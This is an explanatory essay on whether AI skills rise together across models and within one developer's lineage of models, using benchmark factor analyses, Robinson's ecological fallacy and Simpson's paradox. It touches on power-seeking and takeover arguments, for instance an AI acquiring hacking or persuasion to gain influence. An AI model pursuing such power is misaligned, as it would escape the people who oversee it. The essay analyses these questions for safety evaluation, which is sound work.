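# Do AI skills rise together? Correlations across models and skill changes within one model lineage

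## Two claims about how AI skills go together

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems, exam questions or puzzles, with a rule for scoring the answers. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even when the tasks seem unrelated. A separate claim is that when a developer makes a model more capable, it gets better at everything, including skills that bring power over people or computers, such as persuasion and hacking. People often infer the second claim from the first, but each needs its own evidence.

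OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the best model for software engineering to date". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on abilities and safety published with the model, usually compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose, for example, that a reader knows only that Astra writes better code than GPT-5.6 Sol and wants to know whether it is also more persuasive. It isn't enough to reason that models that code better tend to persuade better. That premise comes from comparing models by different companies, with different data and budgets, while the reader's question is about what changed between two models from the same company. OpenAI could have made all its gains in coding through work that had no effect on how persuasive the model is.

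The premise is the *population claim* that, across models from many developers, those better at one skill tend to be better at others. The conclusion depends on the *lineage claim* that when one lineage becomes more capable, its skills rise together. A lineage is a sequence of models in which each model succeeds the one before it, as Astra succeeds GPT-5.6 Sol.

The lineage claim has a weaker, descriptive reading and a stronger, causal one. The descriptive reading is that the skills rise together, whatever the cause. It would be true if one team at OpenAI improved coding while another separately improved conversation. The causal reading is that a general improvement, such as a larger training run or a better way of learning from the same data, raises a skill without any work aimed at that skill. On this reading, the new model would have become more persuasive even if nobody at OpenAI had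 worked on persuasion. Transfer is a narrower effect, in which training on one skill changes another, as when coding exercises make a model better at mathematics.

Ordinary wording can easily blur the two claims. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, starts from the remark that "models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once". That could equally mean that newer models outperform older ones across the industry or that one developer's model outperforms its own predecessor.

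### How a lineage comes about

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Claude Sonnet 5's pretraining data, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was a mix of publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. An important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a judge or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI uses this method to teach its reasoning models to work through a long chain of thought before they answer, and the models also learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

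A model's training recipe consists of its data, computing power, architecture and post-training methods. A developer can use any of these to favour one skill over another, for instance by adding code to the pretraining text or programming tasks to the reinforcement learning. Very different changes to the recipe can therefore make a model better, and benchmark scores alone do not show which changes the developer made.

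During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Anthropic, which calls them snapshots, ran its automated tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge on several snapshots of Sonnet 5 and reported the highest score on each test. The checkpoints of one training run form a lineage, since each comes from further training of the one before. Successive releases are less closely related, because a developer may train the new model from scratch and carry over only the team, data and methods.

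A model family is a group of models released under one name and built by a similar recipe, often in several sizes at the same time. Families and lineages are easy to confuse. Sonnet 5 succeeds Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic also sells the more capable Opus models, so a list of every Claude release by date jumps between sizes. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of answer choices in 105 language models, uses "lineage" for one provider's successive releases, so its release order mixes Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It therefore adds a second comparison that follows each lineage within a single tier. Without a step like this, a difference between a small model and a large one can be mistaken for progress over time.

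The lineage claim also depends on what "more capable" means. A common measure is an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The scale is arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a number. Harder benchmarks carry more information about general capability. This kind of index is based on the idea of a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores. It is useful for ranking models, but a highly specialised model can score low and still be very capable in its own field. The index also cannot measure skills that none of its benchmarks test.

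### Why none of the claims guarantees another

Imagine three developers, each with an older and a newer model, and tests of coding and persuasion that run from 0 to 100.

| Developer | Older model: coding | Older model: persuasion | Newer model: coding | Newer model: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 32 | 40 | 28 |
| B | 50 | 52 | 60 | 48 |
| C | 70 | 72 | 80 | 68 |

In this invented data, the population claim holds across the six models. The correlation between coding and persuasion is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. The lineage claim is false in all three lineages, even on its descriptive reading, because every developer gained ten points in coding and lost four in persuasion. Both results are possible because the developers differ far more from one another than any of them changes between releases. Someone who used the six models to predict developer B's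 next release would expect persuasion to rise with coding and would get the direction wrong.

Even if persuasion rose with coding in every lineage, the causal reading could still be wrong. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that show why. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely unrelated work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that do many things, so the scores rise together. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

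AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go-playing system, resembles the contingent world because it was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. Early large language models resemble the deep world because they learned only to predict web text, yet beat specialised systems at one language task after another. The difference between the worlds matters most for skills that developers neglect, which rise anyway in the deep world but stay where they were in the contingent one. In the contingent world, even the skills that customers want keep rising only as long as somebody pays for each of them.

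The causal reading can be true while the descriptive one is false. Suppose a larger training run adds six points to a model's persuasion score, but the developer, worried about manipulation, also removes persuasive writing from the training data, which lowers the score by eight. The new model scores two points lower than the old one, even though the general improvement did raise the skill.

The causal reading doesn't guarantee the population claim either. Small firms might make sales and companion chatbots that are trained heavily on conversation but code poorly, while large laboratories make models that code very well but persuade poorly. Models that code better would then be less persuasive across the market as a whole, even though a general improvement within each firm could still raise both skills.

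So the population claim can be evidence about a lineage, but it isn't proof by itself. The strength of that evidence depends on whether new versions differ from old ones in the same ways that strong models on the market differ from weak ones.

### What depends on the difference

Some skills matter more than others because a person, or an AI system itself, could use them to gain real-world influence. The usual examples of these power-relevant skills are hacking, persuasion, strategy and AI research. Arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe rely heavily on such skills, but differ in how much they depend on the skills appearing together.

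The most careful versions require rather little. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) counts a system as advanced if it outperforms the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring significant power when done at a high level, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. A system that is brilliant at engineering but has no skill at persuasion could qualify. Carlsmith grants that intelligence has many dimensions, but thinks one system can still be more intelligent than another, much as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack.

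The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom allows that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, but adds that one with strong AI research skills might build its own social skills. This could happen even if the causal reading of the lineage claim is false, because the AI would be working directly on the missing skill. There would still be a period when it had strong research skills but lacked social skills.

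Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, respond to the objection that intelligence is many skills in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that it is, with "substantial overlap". In their example, it is hard to say which of two siblings is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but easy if one is better at two thousand things and the other at one. Their argument depends on AI systems continuing to improve over an ever-wider range of skills and eventually surpassing humans at those of great practical importance. It does not establish whether AI will have any particular skill, such as persuasion, by the time it can code.

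People often make the bolder inference that a system far ahead in general capability will be far ahead in every power-relevant skill, including those nobody has tested. The population claim alone does not support this, because it describes a tendency, with exceptions, among existing models, while the inference is about one future model further along its lineage than any in the sample. The inference requires the lineage claim and, for skills nobody has worked on, the causal reading as well. Even then, it would remain unclear how much power the system would gain. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

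Developers already use the causal reading to explain what their models can do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train that model to find and exploit software flaws, and that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This explanation suits hacking well, because exploiting a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. Persuasion is much less closely related to code, so the same explanation may not apply to it.

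A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, can assume the opposite without stating it. A developer might reason that because it did no work on persuasion and has seen no sign of a problem, it can treat the new model as no more persuasive than the last. If the new model is much more capable overall, that reasoning holds only if the lineage claim is false for persuasion. If skills do rise together, the safety case is incomplete without a persuasion test, even if the developer never trained the model to persuade.

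Whether such a gap exists depends partly on policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as its tracked categories of dangerous capability. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind (2026), by contrast, has added an exploratory capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation.

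Anthropic tests a related skill by giving a model simulated social media tools and telling it to run a voter-suppression or polarisation campaign. It scores the model against 70 criteria per scenario, such as posting at realistic hours. The test uses a "helpful-only" variant with reduced harmlessness training, because the released model would refuse and the score would then reflect its willingness rather than its ability. Running a network of fake accounts and changing one person's mind are both loosely called "persuasion", but a lineage could improve at one without improving at the other.

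Anthropic used Sonnet 5's general capability as a proxy for specific skills, both to justify safeguards and to justify lighter testing. Sonnet 5 is broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had conservatively treated as able to help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, so Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 matching safeguards. Sonnet 5 does not go beyond Anthropic's most capable models, so the company ran only automated biological and chemical evaluations and skipped expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour) and trials with human participants. Both decisions are sensible if specific skills closely follow general capability. If they do not, the safeguards may guard against a skill the model lacks, and the lighter testing may miss a dangerous skill that is stronger than the model's general capability suggests.

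Mistakes about the lineage claim are harmful in either direction. A developer or regulator who wrongly assumes that persuasion improved as much as coding may hold back a useful model, use limited testing effort on the wrong danger, and believe the system has a route to power that it lacks. One who wrongly assumes that persuasion did not improve may release a model without the safeguards it needs and learn of the skill only when somebody uses it in a real influence campaign.

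## What comparisons across many models show

The evidence for the population claim comes from tables of scores in which each row is a model and each column is a benchmark. Researchers analyse these tables with statistical methods that psychologists developed for human test results but that also work for AI models. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain the pattern.

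### From a table of scores to a general factor

An invented example with five models and three benchmarks is enough to show the steps.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Q | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| R | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| S | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| T | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The average on each benchmark is 50. Model P is 20 points below average at coding and 10 below at maths, so the product of its deviations is 200. The products for the other four models are 0, 0, 100 and 400, for a total of 700. A large positive total means that models above average on one benchmark are mostly above average on the other. Dividing the total by the spread of the scores turns it into a correlation. Here the spread is the sum of the squared deviations, which is 1,000 for every benchmark, so the correlation is 0.7. The other two pairs of benchmarks also give 0.7. A correlation matrix is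 a grid of these numbers, with a row and a column for each benchmark.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. It usually starts by rescaling every benchmark to a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate. Three benchmarks then have a total variance of 3. Because the three correlations in the example are equal, the weights are equal too, and the first component amounts to each model's average score. Its variance is 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4, or 80% of the total. The other two components account for 10% each.

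"Explains 80% of the variance" therefore describes how these five models differ. It does not mean that 80% of a model's coding skill comes from a general ability, or that raising that ability would get a developer 80% of the way to a better coder. The figure also depends on which models are included. Without S and T, the three remaining models all average 40, every correlation falls to −0.5, and the general component disappears. A sample that runs from very weak models to very strong ones will almost always have a large first component.

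Principal components summarise all the variance, including noise and the quirks of single benchmarks, while a related method, factor analysis, tries to isolate the variance that benchmarks share. It treats each score as a hidden factor multiplied by a number called a loading, plus something unique to that benchmark. In the example, a loading of about 0.84 on every benchmark reproduces the correlations, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. The factor then accounts for 70% of the total variance and 100% of the shared variance. The same table can therefore give 80%, 70% or 100%, depending on the method and which variance is counted, so percentages from different studies are only loosely comparable.

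With more benchmarks, researchers also have to decide how many dimensions are real. A common method, parallel analysis, shuffles each benchmark's scores across models to break any link between benchmarks, and keeps only the components larger than chance would usually produce.

### Early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a public set of language-model tests. Most of the models were GPT-3, its successor InstructGPT and their rivals of the time, in several sizes. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. They explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, so none dominated. Burnell and colleagues identified one factor with reasoning (such as mathematics and pattern puzzles), one with comprehension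 (such as summarising news articles) and one with language modelling (predicting the next piece of text).

The reasoning and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample. Models with instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. Burnell and colleagues concluded that improving one ability might impair another. They acknowledged that their three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, which is unsurprising with barely more language models than tasks. However, a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way.

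Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor in a far larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were near-copies of one another, so the researchers removed models that were too alike, including those with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which left 591. Every correlation among the 12 tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. The general factor explained 66% of the variance. Larger models tended to score higher on it (the correlation with parameter count was 0.54), but the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters.

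Many of those 12 tests were similar. Nine came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and scores on European history and US history correlated at 0.97. None of the 12 tested spatial reasoning or short-term memory. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor.

They also left open what the factor is. A model might do well everywhere because it can solve unfamiliar problems, or because it has absorbed more of the material that exams cover, which they call "achievement". Both explanations fit the same correlations, but they have different implications for a skill that exams do not cover. Strong models should be good at that skill if they are good at new problems in general, but if they have mostly learned more exam material, their scores are little help in predicting how well they will do.

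### Harder tests and newer models

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in maths, coding, reasoning and other subjects, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and not the size of the gaps between them. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the overall correlation came mostly from pairs of similar benchmarks, the figure for different categories would be much lower.

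Some of this agreement is to be expected when a benchmark covers models of widely different ability. METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement. Many of the correlations are also based on only a handful of models.

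The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this agreement into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher, it should score 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and 95% on one with a slope of 3.

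A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Models can still be compared when they were tested on different benchmarks. If one was tested on an old benchmark and another on a new one, a third model tested on both can link them. Only the differences between C and D affect the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero, and the researchers set one by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0.

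Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model, an assumption they say is false but chose for simplicity. The index therefore cannot be evidence that capability has only one dimension, but the accuracy of its predictions can. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. The errors have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 on the index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but two models with the same score can still have quite different strengths.

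Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component explained about half of the variance, with positive weights of similar size on tests as different as graduate-level science questions and programming. The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was borderline by parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

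A Claude-like score means that a model is worse at maths, and better at using a computer, than its general level would suggest. The model may still be good at maths in absolute terms. Epoch AI takes the component as evidence, which it admits is weak, for the "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. Anthropic had concentrated on coding tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps, and its models of 2024 and 2025 did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. The table also had many gaps, which the analysts filled with estimates from the five most similar models, and this tends to make unusual profiles look more ordinary.

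Two analyses from 2026 use the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests every model under the same conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

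Haznitrama and colleagues then gave ten models puzzles adapted from neuropsychological tests. Models' average scores on these puzzles correlated strongly (0.86) with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. The exception was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. When the models received this puzzle as images, their accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with their standard benchmark scores. Ten models are too few to settle anything, but a strong factor among the usual benchmarks does not guarantee that scores on an unusual test will follow the same pattern.

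In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard with 421 configurations. Each configuration is a model at one reasoning effort setting, so the same model can appear several times. Only 96 configurations had results on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. Across those 96, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The first principal component explained 79% of the variance, and its scores rose with release date, which is one possible cause of the correlations.

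That result seems to favour one dimension, but Zhu also ran a second kind of test, which gave mixed results. It hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted the missing scores from the other eleven, first with one general factor and then with three factors. Under the prediction methods that fitted best, three factors predicted the scores better. They reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. This improvement was small, but its confidence interval excluded zero. Under another family of methods, one factor predicted the scores better.

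A set of benchmarks can thus pass the usual test for a single factor and still hold useful information about more specific skills. The number of factors a study reports depends partly on its rule for keeping them. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues (2026), who used a more permissive rule, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Most of these analyses pool models from different years, so they could miss a change over time in how skills correlate. Krakauer (2026) looked for such a change in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Most scores came from developers' own reports, and 58% of the possible model-benchmark scores were missing. Among the 19 models with complete results on five core benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, or 77% after removing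 the trend over time.

Krakauer then grouped the models by period, four in all, and repeated the analysis within each. This version used four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
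| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, laboratories in the second period all used the same method, training larger models on more text, so their models differed mainly in how far they had taken it. Their methods later diverged. Some laboratories built reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, whose lead over other models was larger in hard maths and science than in general knowledge.

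The explanation is plausible, but each period contains only three to eight models. With three models, the first component must account for at least half of the variance whatever the scores are, because three points always lie in a plane. The 64% for the last period, which has four models, is also weak evidence. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to see what chance would produce, and about one shuffle in twenty gave a first component above 64%. Chance produces large first components more often with four models, so the 64% is compatible with a strong general factor and also with none. Krakauer calls the apparent second factor in the last period a descriptive observation, since four models are too few for parallel analysis.

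The evidence is somewhat better for the earlier fall, between the second and third periods, because it also appears on the five core benchmarks, where the share drops from 92% to 77% with seven models in each period. The choice of a few models could still account for much of this fall. The benchmarks may also have become too easy. When most strong models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, which does not correlate across tests. In Zhu's larger sample from July 2026, on newer tests, the first component still explains 79% of the variance. The two studies use different benchmarks, so this figure does not directly continue the series, but it is hard to reconcile with a steep decline in the general factor.

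Krakauer also argues that skills trade off against one another once the general factor is removed. After the study subtracted the first component from the scores of the 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. A real trade-off would matter a great deal for the lineage claim, but the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. When the first component weights all benchmarks about equally, subtracting it leaves each model with deviations that add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25. The same constraint produced the correlations of −0.5 for models P, Q and R in the example, which had identical averages.

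The departures from that average are more informative. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. So models that are unusually good at competition maths for their general level also tend to be unusually good at hard science, and the same is true of simple arithmetic and writing short programs.

### Hacking and general capability

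Exam questions and programming tasks provide little direct evidence about power-relevant skills. Hacking is the easiest of these skills to compare with general capability, because Epoch AI calculates a separate Cyber ECI that includes many cybersecurity benchmarks that are not in its general index. Comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models provides a rough test. The open-weight models trail, and if hacking skill followed general capability exactly, they would trail by about the same amount in both.

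In October 2026 the best open-weight model on the cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag in general capability seems to be shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked back from each open model to the first publicly available closed model that had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

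Open-weight models lag closed ones by six or seven months in hacking and three in general capability, but the two figures come from different indices, dates and models. The difference may therefore not mean that open-weight developers have neglected hacking, or that closed developers have worked on it especially hard. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public only on 4 November, after the cyber comparison. Epoch AI's own general index is a fairer match, and it shows an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, which reduces the difference to two or three months.

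Other evidence makes the extra lag in hacking look even smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The low end of the newer range equals the general lag. Epoch AI also has some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the general lag look shorter than it is. On these figures, hacking ability broadly follows general capability across the two groups of models, perhaps with an extra delay of a few months for the open ones.

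Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer and Zhu did not test persuasion, so none of these studies has a comparable figure for it.

The population claim is well supported for the skills that benchmarks measure. It holds for models from 2020 and from 2026, and for both exam questions and imitations of paid work. The remaining disputes are mostly about how many smaller factors accompany the general one. But the correlations don't depend on which models succeed others. Shuffling the rows of the tables, so that GPT-5 no longer came after GPT-4o, would leave every correlation and loading the same, so these results can't show what changed between a model and its successor.

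## Why a correlation across models need not hold inside one lineage

Sociologists faced the same problem with census data. They wanted to know how individuals behaved but often had figures only for whole areas, so they calculated correlations across the areas. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to show how misleading this can be.

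Among people aged ten and over, about 10% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the United States. Across individuals, being foreign-born therefore had a small positive correlation with being illiterate (0.12). But when Robinson compared the Census Bureau's nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was −0.62. It was negative because immigrants had mostly settled in regions where illiteracy was rare.

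A correlation across groups can be much larger than the correlation across individuals, even when both have the same sign. Black Americans had a higher illiteracy rate than white Americans, and the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 across individuals, 0.77 across the 48 states, and 0.95 across the nine regions. Larger areas tend to give larger correlations because averaging over many people removes most of the differences among them. Averaging each skill's scores by AI company would tend to inflate the correlation between skills for the same reason.

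Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups is called ecological inference, and assuming that a correlation across groups matches the correlation across individuals is the ecological fallacy. Group totals cannot expose this mistake because different patterns within a group can produce the same totals. New England had 6.7 million people aged ten or over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Only 4,000 people were both, but the totals would have been the same if none of the 76,000 Black people had been illiterate, or if all of them had been. Similarly, a lineage's average scores in coding and persuasion do not show whether the models in it that were better at coding were also better at persuasion.

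### Splitting the correlation into two parts

Benchmark tables usually have one row per model, so a single lineage can have several rows. Correlations computed from them therefore mix differences between lineages with changes within lineages, and a short derivation separates the two.

A model's distance from the average of all models is the sum of two smaller distances, one from the model to its own lineage's average and one from that average to the overall average. This is true for coding and for persuasion. Multiplying a model's coding distance by its persuasion distance therefore gives four products. One involves only the lineage averages, one involves only the model's position inside its lineage, and two mix them. Inside any lineage, the distances from its own average add up to zero, so the mixed products cancel over the lineage as a whole. What remains is

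Σ(x − X)(y − Y) = Σ(a − X)(b − Y) + Σ(x − a)(y − b)

where x and y are a model's two scores, a and b are its lineage's averages, X and Y are the averages of all models, and Σ means adding up over every model. The left side is the total, the first term on the right is the between-lineage part, and the last term is the within-lineage part. Dividing all three by the number of models turns them into covariances.

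The earlier example of developers A, B and C can show this in numbers if we give each developer three models and change the scores slightly. Within each lineage, every new model scores ten points higher on coding than the one before and two points lower on persuasion. The three lineages average 30, 50 and 70 on both skills.

| Model | Coding | Persuasion | Total product | Between lineages | Within lineage | Mixed |
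|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20 | 32 | 540 | 400 | −20 | 160 |
| A2 | 30 | 30 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 40 | 28 | 220 | 400 | −20 | −160 |
| B1 | 40 | 52 | −20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| B2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 60 | 48 | −20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| C1 | 60 | 72 | 220 | 400 | −20 | −160 |
| C2 | 70 | 70 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| C3 | 80 | 68 | 540 | 400 | −20 | 160 |
| Sum | | | 2,280 | 2,400 | −120 | 0 |

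Model A1, for example, is 30 points below the overall average at coding and 18 below at persuasion, so its total product is 540. Its lineage averages 20 points below on both skills, which gives 400. Within the lineage, A1 is 10 points below average at coding but 2 above at persuasion, which gives −20. The mixed products, which multiply the lineage's deviation on one skill by A1's deviation within the lineage on the other, add the remaining 160. A3's mixed products cancel this 160.

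As before, dividing each sum by the spread gives a correlation. Coding and persuasion now have different spreads, so the divisor is the square root of their product.

| Comparison | Sum of products | Coding spread | Persuasion spread | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 2,280 | 3,000 | 2,424 | 0.85 |
| Lineage averages | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1 |
| Within lineages | −120 | 600 | 24 | −1 |

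The pooled correlation, the kind that the studies of many models report, ignores lineage. It is 0.85 even though coding and persuasion move in exactly opposite directions in every lineage. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The ecological fallacy is similar because differences between groups also hide what happens inside them. But the fallacy is an inference from group averages alone, while Simpson's paradox can mislead someone who has data on every individual.

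An equation of Robinson's shows how much each part contributes. Rearranged for lineages, it is

pooled correlation = √(st) × between-lineage correlation + √((1 − s)(1 − t)) × within-lineage correlation

where s and t are the shares of the variation in coding and persuasion that lie between lineages. In the example these are 80% and 99%, so the between-lineage correlation has a weight of 0.89 and the within-lineage correlation a weight of only 0.04. If persuasion had risen by two points with each release instead of falling, the pooled correlation would have been 0.93. Completely reversing what happens inside the lineages would have changed it by less than 0.1.

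Real lineages have changed much more than the invented ones above, which makes the pooled correlation more informative. If half of the variation in each skill lies between lineages, the pooled correlation is the average of the between-lineage and within-lineage correlations. Zhu's average correlation across benchmarks was 0.79, and since the between-lineage correlation cannot exceed 1, the within-lineage correlation would have to be at least 0.58. If 70% of the variation lay between lineages, the minimum would be 0.30. At 90% there would be no minimum, and skills could move in opposite directions inside every lineage.

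So a high pooled correlation can sometimes show that two skills rise together within lineages, if we also know how much of the variation lies within them. The result would be an average, so a single lineage could still be an exception. It would also support only the descriptive reading of the lineage claim.

### When a general factor also describes change

A general factor summarises many correlations across models, so it also need not describe how skills change within one lineage. A rise in general ability between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could explain improvements in all of Astra's skills only if the change from Sol to Astra followed the same dimension as the differences between companies. Finding the same factor in thousands more models would not show that it did.

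Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Some of them study how a person functions and others study how people differ, and Borsboom and Haslbeck note in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that results rarely transfer from one kind of analysis to the other. Peter Molenaar published the best-known argument for this in 2004. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, Molenaar (2015) restates it using an imaginary box of test scores, with people along one edge, tests along another and dates along the third. A study of many people on one date uses one slice of the box, a study of one person on many dates uses a slice at right angles to it, and the two slices need not have the same correlations. For AI, the edges would be lineages, benchmarks and releases.

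When they do have the same statistical properties, the process is ergodic, a term from thermodynamics. For scores that follow a normal distribution, Molenaar gives two conditions:

- **Stability over time.** Average scores stay constant, there are no cycles, and the relationship between scores on two dates depends only on how far apart the dates are.
- **The same process in everyone.** In a factor model, every person must have the same number of factors, the same loadings and the same amount of measurement error.

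Molenaar argues that if either condition fails, no lawful relation connects results for a population with results for an individual. At least one condition almost always fails for learning and development, because they involve growth. Simulations by Hunter, Fisher and Geier also illustrate how processes within people can be independent of differences between people.

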